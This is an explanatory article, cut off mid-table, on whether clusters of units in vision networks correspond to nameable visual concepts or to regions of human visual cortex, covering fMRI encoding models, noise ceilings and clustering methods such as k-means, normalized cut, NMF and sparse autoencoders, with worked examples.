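# Do Groups of Units in Vision Networks Match Visual Concepts or Brain Regions?

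## What are units, visual concepts and brain regions?

A vision network is a computer program that learns from examples how to turn an image into numbers through a series of steps, called layers. Each layer of a trained network computes thousands of numbers, and researchers call each of these a unit, by analogy with a neuron. Nobody chooses what each unit responds to, so researchers have to work it out after training. One common way is to sort the units into groups that respond alike. Researchers can then ask whether a group stands for a visual concept, meaning something a person can name or point to in a picture, like a wheel, a face or the foreground. They can also ask whether the group corresponds to a region of the human visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight.

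Papers that report a match with visual concepts or brain regions are easy to find, but some group units, others group pieces of images, and others group points in the brain, often under the same name.

### How a network turns an image into a table

A convolutional network, the older of the two main designs, slides small filters over the image. A filter is a small grid of weights. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the results, so each filter produces a map, called a channel, of where its pattern occurs. The next layer's filters run over these maps, so later channels respond to combinations of edges, then textures, then perhaps a wheel. The maps usually shrink from layer to layer, so a deep layer has fewer positions and each position covers more of the image.

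A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. An image of height h and width w gives hw/p² patches of side p, in the notation of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). The network flattens the pixels of each patch into a list, multiplies the list by a matrix of learned weights to get a vector, and adds information about the patch's position. It also puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the same procedure for current models that combine images with text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with a self-attention step that mixes information between them, and the class token ends up as a summary of the whole image.

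The number of vectors stays the same at every layer. In the textbook's example, nine patches and a class token make ten vectors. More typically, an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which together with the class token make 197 vectors of 768 numbers each. *AlignedCut* (Yang, Gee and Shi, 2024) uses three networks of this shape, each with 12 layers.

With either design, what a layer computes for one image is a table with a row for each position and a column for each channel. Here is an invented one, far too small to be real, for a photograph of a dog on a lawn:

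| Patch | Channel A | Channel B | Channel C | Channel D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog's body | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Strictly, a unit is a single cell and a channel is a whole column, which holds the same feature computed at every position. Because the units in a column differ only in where they apply, researchers mostly group whole columns. The term "unit group" covers groups of units and groups of channels. The row labels are not exact either, because in a transformer, after the first round of self-attention, the row for the dog's head also holds information from the rest of the picture.

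### What the networks learn to do

The table's contents depend on the training objective, which is the goal the network is trained to meet. A few objectives come up often in comparisons with the brain.

| Network | Task during training | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier | Pick the right object label for a photograph | A label for each image |
| CLIP | Match each image with its own caption rather than with other captions | Captions |
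| SimCLR, MoCo | Give altered copies of one image similar vectors, and different images different vectors | Only the images |
| DINO | Match the output of a slowly updated copy of the network on another view of the same image | Only the images |
| MAE | Fill in the pixels of hidden patches | Only the images |
| SAM | Outline the object that a click, a box or a phrase indicates | Outlines, without object names |

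Some of the networks in this table are related. DINOv2, the later version of DINO, also fills in hidden patches, but it predicts internal features where MAE predicts pixels. SAM's training started from the weights of an MAE, so agreement between SAM and MAE is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated networks.

### The visual cortex and its regions

Signals from the eyes reach the cortex at V1, at the back of the head. Each small piece of V1 responds to edges of certain orientations in one small part of the view. *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* reports this orientation preference in people looking at ordinary photographs. V2, V3 and V4 come next, and their neurons respond to progressively larger parts of the view and more complicated features. These early areas are laid out as maps, in which neighbouring points of cortex respond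 to neighbouring points of the view. To find the borders between areas, experimenters move bars, wedges and rings slowly across a screen and record which screen position activates each point in the brain.

Further on, researchers define regions by what they respond to most:

- Faces: the fusiform face area (FFA) and the occipital face area (OFA).
- Bodies: the extrastriate body area (EBA) and the fusiform body area (FBA).
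- Places: the parahippocampal place area (PPA), which prefers scenes, and the occipital place area (OPA), which researchers link to navigation and spatial layout.
- Written words: the visual word form area (VWFA).

Any such named patch of cortex is called a region of interest, or ROI. Selectivity means a stronger response to one category than to others. A face region still responds to houses, but less strongly than to faces.

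The exact locations of these regions vary from person to person, so researchers find them in each person with a functional localizer, a short scan made for this purpose, rather than with an atlas. The localizer fLoc, from the Grill-Spector laboratory, uses greyscale pictures from ten categories: words, numbers, bodies, limbs, adult faces, child faces, corridors, houses, cars and instruments. The person in the scanner sees eight pictures from one category in four seconds, then eight from another, while watching for frames that contain only background. For every point in the brain, the analysis then compares the response to faces with the response to all the other categories and computes a t-value, the difference divided by its uncertainty. Researchers label a cluster of high t-values in roughly the expected place as that person's FFA.

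A localizer can only find selectivity for things it shows. fLoc's ten categories don't include food, so it can't identify a food region even if the brain has one. Someone also has to draw the borders of each region, and experts sometimes disagree about whether a cluster of face-selective points is the FFA or the OFA behind it, or whether two nearby clusters should both count as the FFA.

### The Natural Scenes Dataset

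Much recent work comparing networks with brains uses the same set of brain scans, the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD). To make it, Allen, Naselaris, Kay and their co-authors (*A massive 7T fMRI dataset*, 2022) scanned eight people 30 to 40 times each over a year. They used functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen, a delayed and indirect sign of neural activity, in small volumes of tissue called voxels. The scanner had a very strong 7-Tesla magnet and recorded voxels 1.8 millimetres on a side. Even a voxel that small contains a great many neurons, so a "face-selective voxel" is quite different from a "face-selective unit" in a network.

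The images came from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday photographs with the objects outlined and named. Each photograph stayed on the screen for three seconds, followed by a one-second gap, and the person pressed a button to report whether it had appeared before. Each person was meant to see 10,000 images three times each, 9,000 of them unique to that person and 1,000 shared by everyone. Four of the eight people did not finish because of summer absences and the retirement of the scanner. Each person saw between 9,209 and 10,000 images, and only 515 of the shared images were seen three times by all eight. Some studies, including *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, use only the data from the four people who finished.

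NSD has a great deal of data per person but only eight participants, who had the best data of the 14 people the team screened. *A large-scale fMRI dataset for the visual processing of naturalistic scenes* (Gong, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) has more participants but far fewer images per person, with 57,120 images across 30 people.

People are overrepresented in the photographs, and at least 90% of the images contain two or more of COCO's object categories. This makes it hard to tie a voxel to one concept. For example, faces tend to appear with bodies in ordinary photographs, so a response to faces is hard to separate from a response to bodies.

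### Encoding models, R² and the noise ceiling

An encoding model links the network's table to the voxels. It predicts each voxel's response to an image from the network's features, nearly always as a weighted sum. In the simplest version, which Yang and colleagues use in *AlignedCut*, the model averages every column over all the patches and then applies one set of weights per voxel. For the dog photograph the column averages are 2, 2, 1.5 and 2. Three imaginary voxels might have these weights:

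| Voxel | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Weight on D | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Averaging over the whole image discards position, so it suits V1 poorly. When Allen and colleagues built encoding models on convolutional networks, they instead gave each voxel a pooling field, a soft window over the image. A V1 voxel with its window on the top of the dog photograph would draw its features mostly from the sky row. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (Yang, Gee and Shi, 2024) uses a method called FactorTopy. In addition to channel weights, it fits a position in the image, a mixture of layers and a balance between the local patches and the class token for each voxel, and it pushes neighbouring voxels towards similar choices.

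Regression on a set of training images supplies the weights. The test is how well they predict responses to images that played no part in the fitting, and the usual score is R², the share of the variation that the model predicts:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the voxel's mean)

Suppose voxel 1's responses to four such images, starting with the dog, were 7, 5, 3 and 1, and the model predicted 4, 5, 4 and 3. The mean response is 4. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 20 and the squared prediction errors to 14, so R² is 1 − 14/20, or 0.3. R² would be 1 if every prediction were exact and 0 if the model always predicted the mean.

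Is 0.3 any good? That depends on how noisy the voxel is. The same photograph never produces quite the same response twice, and no model that sees only the image can predict the difference. The noise ceiling is the largest share of the variation that such a model could predict. Allen and colleagues estimate it from the repeated showings as

noise ceiling = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance / n)

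where n is the number of showings in the average. Suppose voxel 1's true responses vary from image to image with a variance of 3, while its responses to one and the same image vary with a variance of 6. Averaging three showings cuts the noise to 2, and the ceiling is 3/5, or 0.6. The model's 0.3 is therefore half of what was there to predict. With a single showing the ceiling would fall to 3/9.

Real voxels are noisier than this. The average ceiling in NSD's visual cortex is 36% with three showings, equivalent to a correlation of 0.60 between prediction and response. The same formula implies a ceiling of only about 16% for a single showing. In *Brain Decodes Deep Nets*, Yang and colleagues report R² on single showings without dividing by the ceiling, and the best CLIP model in their comparison averages about 0.13. That score is low on a scale from 0 to 1 but fairly high relative to a ceiling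 of 0.16. The comparison is rough because the two numbers come from different selections of people and voxels.

Allen and colleagues found that prediction accuracy in V1 to V4 rose and fell with the noise ceiling from voxel to voxel, so a brain map of raw scores partly shows where the scanner got a clean signal. Raw scores still allow a fair comparison of two networks on the same voxels, but comparing V1 with the FFA requires at least correcting for the noise ceiling. "Noise" here includes any signal the image did not cause, even real brain activity, such as the effects of drifting attention.

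In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) object that accuracy on unseen data shows that an encoding model fits, but not that it has captured how the brain is organised. Correcting scores of this kind for a ceiling does not address that objection.

### Three different things to group

The two tables above contain three sets of things a researcher could sort: the columns of the first table, its rows, and the voxels of the second.

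Grouping the columns by similarity gives two groups of units, because channels A and B are high on the dog and zero elsewhere, while C and D show roughly the reverse pattern. Four rows are little evidence, so in practice researchers stack the tables of thousands of images. Each column then becomes a very long list, and the choice of algorithm starts to matter. Grouping the columns bears directly on whether different groups of units do different jobs. If A and B also respond to dogs in other pictures and to little else, the group is a candidate for the concept "dog". If they respond to whatever is in the foreground, "foreground" is the better name. A researcher can also switch the group off to see which abilities suffer, or check whether it predicts one brain region better than C and D do.

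The rows can be grouped just as easily. The head and the body have similar values across the four channels, and so do the grass and the sky. This grouping separates the dog from the background, and a researcher can measure how much the dog's patches overlap with a human-drawn outline. A close match does not require a dog channel, or even a small set of dog channels, since two rows can be similar because they agree a little on each of 768 values.

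*AlignedCut* groups about seven million rows (1,000 images, 197 rows per layer, 12 layers and three networks), but its abstract describes a clustering of channels. This is because the high values in a row pick out a set of channels, which Yang and colleagues treat as a hypothesis about which channels belong together. They argue that if the same set recurs across images, layers and networks, it is very unlikely to be an accident. That seems a fair argument that the pattern is real, but going from groups of rows to groups of channels is still an inference. One channel can also belong to several such sets, which would be odd for a unit with a single function. The rows can't be related to the brain until the encoding weights translate them into predicted voxel responses.

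Suppose voxels 1 and 2 have nearly the same weights and voxel 3 has different ones. The first two then form a voxel group, which is a set of locations in the brain. In *Brain Decodes Deep Nets*, Yang and colleagues sorted voxels into 20 clusters by their weights and found that the clusters largely line up with known brain regions. The figure showing these clusters is titled "Channel Clustering", but its caption identifies the clustered items as voxels.

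If voxel groups match a localizer's regions, that is good evidence that the network's features preserve the differences between those regions, but poor evidence that the network contains matching groups of units. The voxels of the FFA already respond alike, and a regression tends to give similar weights to voxels with similar responses, whichever network supplies the features, as long as those features predict something. If the information in channels A and B were spread over 700 channels, none of which responded especially to dogs, voxels 1 and 2 would still end up in the same group.

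## How are groups of units found?

Voxel groups are poor evidence about a network's own units, so the search for unit groups has to start with the network alone. Some methods sort the rows of the network's table, some sort the columns, and others use the weights between consecutive layers instead.

### K-means on patch vectors

K-means sorts items into K groups, where the researcher chooses K. The algorithm starts with K points called centres. It puts every item with its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes. Along the way it lowers the total

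Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − c(i)‖²

where aᵢ is the list of channel values for patch i and c(i) is the centre of that patch's group.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, applied this to VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. For one kind of vehicle at a time, they cropped each photograph to the object, sampled rows from a layer's table at random positions, scaled each row to length 1, and clustered the rows. They found the scaling critical; it made the clusters depend on the pattern of values in each row and not on their overall strength. They ignored where in the picture a row came from, so rows from a wheel on the left and a wheel on the right could be in the same cluster.

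K-means produces groups of patches. Wang and colleagues call each group a "visual concept" by definition, before any comparison with human labels. They hypothesized that a pattern across many channels represents an object part, and each group's centre is such a pattern, with a value for every channel in the layer. K-means assigns every patch to exactly one group, even a patch that is half wheel and half road.

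### Spectral clustering by normalized cut

Spectral clustering compares the patches with each other instead of with centres. It starts from a square table A of affinities, one for each pair of patches. Yang and colleagues, in *AlignedCut*, use

Aᵢⱼ = exp(cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) − 1)

Two lists of channel values with the same pattern have a cosine of 1 and an affinity of 1, while unrelated lists have a cosine of 0 and an affinity of about 0.37.

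A good grouping leaves little affinity between groups. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, write the quantity to minimise, the normalized cut or n-cut, as

n-cut(X₁, …, Xₖ) = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, everything else) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W is the total affinity between patches inside the group and patches outside it. A patch's degree is the sum of its row in A, and the group's volume, vol, is the sum of its members' degrees. Dividing by the volume stops the method from splitting off single odd patches.

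Finding the exact minimum is impractical for large tables. The usual shortcut is to solve

D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2) x = λx

where D holds the degrees on its diagonal. Each solution x, an eigenvector, gives one number to every patch, and patches in the same group get similar numbers. K-means on the leading eigenvectors then produces the groups.

In a simple example with four patches, patches 1 and 2 are identical, patches 3 and 4 are identical, and the cosine similarity between any patch in the first pair and any patch in the second is 0.

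| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Patch 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Patch 3 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch 4 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 2.74, so the equation amounts to dividing the whole table by 2.74. The first eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1, gives all four patches the same number, so it can't sort them. The second is (1, 1, −1, −1), and its signs separate the pairs. As a check, multiplying the first row of the table by these numbers gives 1 + 1 − 0.37 − 0.37 = 1.26, and dividing that by 2.74 gives the second eigenvalue, 0.46. The remaining two eigenvalues are 0.

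Minimizing the n-cut gives the same grouping. Separating the two pairs cuts four affinities of 0.37, or 1.47 in all, and each pair has a volume of 5.47, so the n-cut is 0.27 + 0.27, or 0.54. Putting patches 1 and 3 in one group and 2 and 4 in the other would give an n-cut of 1.

For real images, Yang and colleagues keep the first 20 eigenvectors. They estimate these from a sample of the patches because the full table would be too large. Using fewer eigenvectors gives coarser groups. For display, they compress each patch's 20 numbers into a colour, so many of the "groups" in their pictures are regions of similar colour with no sharp border.

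Their affinity never falls to zero, so every patch has some link to every other. Other implementations save memory by keeping only the few largest entries in each row of the affinity matrix, and *Neural Normalized Cut* (2025) reports that the number of entries kept severely affects the result.

### Non-negative matrix factorisation

NMF allows an item to belong to several groups. It approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones,

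A ≈ ZD

with no negative number in either. Each row of D is a component, which gives a weight to every channel. Z records how much of each component every patch contains. For the dog photograph, two components do a fair job:

| | Channel A | Channel B | Channel C | Channel D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Component 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

NMF represents the dog's head as 4.5 times component 1, which gives 4.5, 4.5, 0 and 1.1. The true values are 5, 4, 0 and 1. The body is 3.5 times component 1, the grass 3.5 times component 2 and the sky 2.5 times component 2. Channel D has a weight in both components. NMF therefore groups rows and columns at the same time, and both kinds of group are soft.

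*Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks* (Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla, 2025) uses a Bayesian version that favours sparse components. Each row of its tables is an image, and the columns are either voxels or network units, so the same algorithm can find groups of voxels or groups of units.

Ordinary NMF allows no negative values, so its components can't cancel each other, which makes them easier to interpret. But many layers, especially in transformers, produce negative values, so ordinary NMF can't be applied to their tables. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses two variants that accept such tables, semi-NMF and convex-NMF.

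Fel and colleagues also show that several of these methods solve the same problem, minimising ‖A − ZD‖², under different constraints. K-means requires each row of Z to have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most, requires the rows of D to be at right angles to each other. NMF forbids negative values. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) adds that the step from A to Z is non-linear in k-means and NMF but linear in PCA, and suggests that concept extraction may need the non-linearity. Varimax, a variant of PCA and one of the baselines in *SCoCCA* (2026), rotates the components until their weights concentrate on a few entries.

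### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder solves the same problem with a small network. In the version that Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, train on vision models, the encoder, the decoder and the loss are

Z = ReLU(WA + b)

Â = WᵀZ

Loss = ‖Â − A‖² + α‖Z‖₁

A is now the list of channel values for one image. The encoder multiplies it by learned weights W, adds an offset b, and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU step). This gives Z, the activity of the features. The decoder rebuilds the original list from the active features. The first part of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt list, and the second penalises total feature activity, so training pushes most features to zero for each image. Mao and colleagues set α, the constant that balances the two parts, to 0.00086. They use 16 features per channel, or 12,288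 features for a layer of 768 channels. Another common version, TopK, drops the second penalty and keeps only the K most active features.

An SAE feature is a direction, a list of weights over all the channels. The items that strongly activate a feature form a group, and these groups can overlap. Mao and colleagues use the class token for most of their networks, so their items are whole images, whereas Fel and colleagues train on patches.

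When the items are patches, the loss treats each one separately, so shuffling an image's patches along with their codes leaves the loss unchanged. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*. They argue that it helps to break concepts up, so that one feature covers part of a staircase, another covers the next part, and the map of each is full of holes. Their alternative splits each patch's code into two parts, penalising one for differing from the neighbouring patches and leaving the other free to describe local detail.

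Mencattini and colleagues compared standard and spatial SAEs on DINOv2, using photographs in which people had labelled every region. For each label, they took the best single feature and expressed its accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a classifier trained on the labels. With TopK, the spatial version raised this from 57.5% to 65.4%. It also reconstructed the table less well, mostly in the fine detail. They accept the worse reconstruction because a dictionary can reconstruct better by mixing concepts in one feature. Since the spatial version matched the labels better on the same network, holes in a standard SAE's map are weak evidence that the network lacks the concept. K-means and normalized cut on cosines also ignore position, so the same caution applies to them.

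### Clustering the graph of a network's weights

Filan and colleagues group the channels of a convolutional network using only its weights, without running any images through it. They treat each channel as a point in a graph and link channels in neighbouring layers. The strength of a link is the sum of the absolute values in the filter that connects the two channels. They then use spectral clustering to divide the graph into 12 groups of strongly connected channels.

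Any graph with uneven links will cluster to some degree, so they compare each network with copies in which they have shuffled the weights within each layer. The n-cut has a convenient reading here. Pick a group at random, then pick one of its links in proportion to strength. The chance that the link leaves the group is the n-cut divided by the number of groups. Dividing their ImageNet results by 12 gives:

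| Network | Chance of leaving the group | Same, after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 65.8% | 70.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

All of these networks cluster better than nearly all of their shuffled copies, so the effect is real, but it is small. In VGG-16, about two thirds of a group's link strength still goes to units outside the group. The low figures for Inception-V3 are little evidence about learning, since they hardly change when the weights are shuffled. The effect is also not universal. A VGG network that Filan and colleagues trained on small photographs without regularisation (penalties or random disruption that discourage overfitting) clustered far worse than its shuffled copies, with an n-cut of 8.2 compared with 3.8 for the copies.

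To study what makes networks cluster, Filan and colleagues trained simple networks to give the last digit of the sum of two handwritten digits shown side by side, a task that allows each half of the image to be processed separately. Relative to their shuffled copies, these networks clustered more clearly than networks that saw two examples of the same digit and had to name it. But training on a mix of digits and vertical lines did not strengthen clustering compared with training on lines alone. The groups seem to reflect separable computations more than kinds of image, so they are less likely to match visual concepts.

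In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues tested what such groups do. They built one graph from the weights and another from the correlations between channels' responses to images, and clustered both. They then lesioned each group within a layer and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from lesioning random groups of the same size in the same layer. In VGG-16, the drop for a typical group was roughly 13% to 50% larger than for a random one, depending on the graph. In ResNet-18, the typical group was no more important than a random one, though more groups than expected were unusually important.

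Hod and colleagues also checked whether lesioning a group hurt performance on some object classes more than others. In every network they tested, the damage was on average more even across classes than with random groups, so the groups did not each specialise in one object class. The channels in a group did have something in common, because a single synthetic image could usually excite a whole group more strongly than a random set of channels.

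### The rotation test

A simple test shows whether a method's groups depend on the individual channels. Suppose two channels respond to face patches with (1, 0) and to grass patches with (0, 1). Channel 1 is a face channel and channel 2 a grass channel. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that each new channel is a mixture of the old ones:

| Patch | Before: channels 1 and 2 | After: channels 1 and 2 |
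|---|---|---|
| Face | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Grass | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 |

The cosine between face and grass is still 0 and all distances are unchanged, so any method that uses only cosines or distances returns the same patch groups. But no single channel now detects faces, although the two channels together keep all the information. Both new channels respond equally strongly to face and grass. Channel 1 has opposite signs for these patches, but it would be 0 both for a patch with neither and for an equal mixture of the two, so it can't serve as a face detector.

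| Method | What it groups | Do the groups depend on the network's own axes? |
|---|---|---|
| K-means on patch vectors | Patches | No |
| Normalized cut on cosines | Patches | No |
| NMF | Units and images (or patches) together | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | Images or patches, by shared direction | No, unless each channel is rescaled first |
| Weight graph | Units | Yes |
| Correlations between units | Units | Yes |

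A sparse autoencoder finds special directions, but they need not be the network's channels. If we rotate the whole table of activations, the encoder and decoder weights can rotate with it, leaving the feature activity and the loss unchanged. But researchers often rescale every channel to a common spread before training, as Fel and colleagues do, and that step does depend on the axes.

Marvi and colleagues tested PCA and NMF on simulated data built from known sparse components. When they rotated the data and then undid the rotation in the results, PCA returned the same components as before, but NMF returned different ones. They consider NMF's sensitivity to rotation an advantage because brains seem to favour certain axes, and they base a measure of brain–network similarity on it.

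*AlignedCut* computes its cosines on a transformed version of the table rather than the raw one, using a linear map learned to predict brain responses. Such a map can stretch the axes as well as rotate them, and stretching changes the cosines. Yang and colleagues noticed that the image segments got worse after the transformation, so they added a penalty that keeps the leading eigenvectors close to the original ones.

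Either way, a clean face group from k-means or normalized cut can't show whether the network has any face channels.

### Grouping by inputs or by effects

Methods that group units must define what makes two units alike. Two units can respond similarly but have different effects on the network's output. For example, both might respond to photographs of dogs on lawns, but one raises the network's score for "dog" and the other raises its score for "lawn".

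Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, measured how much this matters. Two of their measures look upstream, at what drives a unit: the covariance of two units' responses across images, and the similarity of their sensitivity to changes in the pixels. Two look downstream. One compares how the units affect the network's outputs y,

Sᵢⱼ = | average over images of Σₒ (∂yₒ/∂hᵢ)(∂yₒ/∂hⱼ) |

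where hᵢ is the activity of unit i and the sum runs over the outputs. The other uses the second derivative of the training loss, which measures how far the effect of one unit depends on the activity of the other. With and without normalisation, this makes eight measures.

For each measure, they searched for the grouping with the highest modularity score, Q. Q is the share of all similarity that falls inside groups, minus the share expected by chance given each unit's total similarity. They did this in 249 small networks trained on handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 units.

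The upstream measures largely agreed with each other about which units belong together, as did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families. This gap was already present in untrained networks and shrank slightly with training, so training did not cause it. Similar responses alone are therefore not enough to show that a group of units serves the same function.

These were tiny networks without convolution or attention, and digit images may contain little for groups of units to divide among themselves. In Hod and colleagues' larger networks, groups from weights and groups from responses did about equally well in lesion tests. That doesn't show that the two methods found the same groups, because different groupings can score equally well.

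Lange and colleagues also found that a high Q can reflect redundancy rather than a division of labour. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised Q more than any other setting they tried but barely changed the number of groups. The units within each group had become near-copies of each other.

### Choosing the number of groups

None of these methods supplies a correct number of groups, and that number determines whether a group could match "animal", "dog" or "ear". A drop in the eigenvalues sometimes suggests how many groups to use. In the four-patch example, the eigenvalues are 1, 0.46, 0 and 0, and the drop after the second suggests two groups, but the drop is rarely this clear in real images.

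Wang and colleagues started with as many groups as the layer has channels and then merged similar ones, which left 176 groups for cars. They also tried fixed numbers of groups without merging, and scored how well the groups detect car parts such as wheels and headlights. Average precision rose from 0.40 with 64 groups to 0.48 with 512. Part of that rise comes from the scoring, which uses the best group for each part, so a larger set has more chances of a good match. Even so, more groups do not always raise the score. Fel and colleagues compared SAE features with the directions that a trained classifier uses for its object classes, again taking the best match for each class. For TopK on the network ConvNeXt, the score stayed at 0.17 as the number of features grew from 512 to 32,000.

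Marvi and colleagues use 20 components, a number taken from an earlier study that balanced fit against complexity, and report similar results with 10 to 30. For the weight graph, Filan and colleagues found similar results with 4, 7, 10 or 12 groups, but with 2 groups no network clustered better than its shuffled copies. Maximising Q sets the number of groups automatically, and Lange and colleagues rarely found more than six in their networks. The number still depends on what level of similarity researchers choose to count as chance.

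### Do the same groups come back?

K-means, NMF and sparse autoencoders all start from random values, so different runs can give different results. Filan and colleagues raised the number of random starts for k-means from 10 to 100 for their large ImageNet networks, where the clustering was less stable. Marvi and colleagues run NMF 50 times and combine the runs into a consensus. To measure how much runs differ, Fel and colleagues train the same method four times on the same data, match the dictionary entries of two runs one to one to maximize total similarity, and report the average cosine similarity of the pairs. A score of 1 means that the two runs found the same entries.

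Their results for DINOv2, with 2,000 entries, are:

| Method | R² of the reconstruction | Stability across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

The last row is a method the paper introduces. It builds each dictionary entry as a weighted average of real data points, plus a small correction, so that every entry stays close to what the network produces.

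Fel and colleagues interpret the TopK score to mean that roughly half the concepts return in another run and half are new, but an average of 0.54 could also mean that every entry comes back half changed. Either way, finding a feature in one TopK run is weak evidence that it comes from the network rather than the random seed. High stability is also ambiguous, because close matches are easier to find in a dictionary whose entries resemble each other. The three most stable dictionaries in the table concentrate on far fewer directions than the TopK dictionary, which may partly explain their higher stability.

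Stability also doesn't show that a method finds the right things. To test this, Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects from a known set and checked whether each object had its own feature, active when the object was present and inactive otherwise. With DINOv2, k-means was 77% accurate, PCA 80%, TopK 81%, semi-NMF 83% and the relaxed archetypal SAE 94%. The lower scores are less impressive than they look because, if all objects appear equally often, a feature that never became active would be right 56% of the time with the smallest set (9 objects) and 80% with the largest (20 objects).

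## Do the groups match concepts that people can name?

A patch group that appears in every run could still not match a concept that people can name. In 2015, Wang and colleagues tested their k-means clusters for such a match by using them as detectors for vehicle parts. The clusters came from pool-4, a fairly deep layer of VGG-16 with 512 channels. Wang and colleagues compared the clusters with a single filter that responds to wheels.

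### Clusters as part detectors

A cluster detects a part wherever a patch vector in a new photograph is close enough to the cluster's centre. Wang and colleagues counted a detection as correct if it fell within 56 pixels of a point that people had marked as, for example, a headlight. Accepting vectors farther from the cluster's centre catches more headlights but also produces more false alarms. Average precision summarises this trade-off across all distance limits as a number between 0 and 1. For single filters, they used the strength of the response instead of the distance from a centre. Each part's score comes from whichever cluster or filter detected it best.

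They first used an existing set of labels, with four to seven points per vehicle, and then labelled 9 to 35 parts per vehicle themselves. For the first set, they also trained a classifier on labelled examples to see how much information about parts the layer holds.

| Vehicle | Points: best filter | Points: best cluster | Points: trained classifier | Parts: best filter | Parts: best cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
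| Car | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Bicycle | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Motorbike | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Bus | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Train | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Aeroplane | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The clusters did better than the filters for every vehicle, even though there were 512 filters to choose from and only 176 to 257 clusters. But the clusters also had an advantage, because Wang and colleagues built a separate set for each kind of vehicle, using only photographs of that vehicle, while the same 512 filters have to cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

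The clusters rarely matched parts one to one. Most responded to between one and four parts, usually ones that look alike, such as side windows and front windows. Others responded to the background, such as the sky behind aeroplanes or the track under trains, and a few had no obvious meaning.

The scores also depend on a generous definition of a hit, since a circle with a radius of 56 pixels spans half the shorter side of the photographs, which is 224 pixels. *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) also tested a stricter rule, which required detections to match the labelled squares much more closely. The best single clusters averaged 0.31 under this rule, compared with about 0.55 under the looser one. The average was 0.16 if the method also had to work out the size of the object.

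The 2017 paper's solution was to let 45 clusters vote on each part. A cluster that responds to the top of a wheel votes for a wheel centred slightly lower down. The weight of a vote depends on how much more common the cluster's response is when the part is present than when it is absent. Negative votes are set to zero, so a hidden piece of the wheel does not count against the rest. Voting raised the average to 0.60 when the size was known and 0.53 when it was not, close to the 0.56 of Faster R-CNN, a full network trained to detect the same parts. When the team pasted other objects over the vehicles, voting did slightly better than Faster R-CNN at all three levels of occlusion (0.38 against 0.35 at the mildest).

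The success of voting suggests that the clusters are fragments that have to be combined to detect a part. It does not show that any single cluster represents a part such as a wheel, because voting learns from labelled parts. Some of the evidence for a part also comes from outside it, since the method can find a hidden window from a visible wheel.

### Measuring the overlap between a unit and a concept

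Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, took the opposite approach and looked for concepts in single units. They collected images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them outlined to the pixel. For each channel, they found the level that only 0.5% of its responses across the whole collection exceed. They then enlarged the channel's map to the size of the image, kept the region above that level, and measured how well it covered each concept. The score is intersection over union (IoU):

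IoU = pixels in both the unit's region and the labelled region / pixels in either

Here is an invented unit, scored against the concept "wheel" on three tiny images:

| Image | Unit's region | Labelled "wheel" | In both | In either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 30 | 50 | 20 | 60 |
| Bicycle | 20 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
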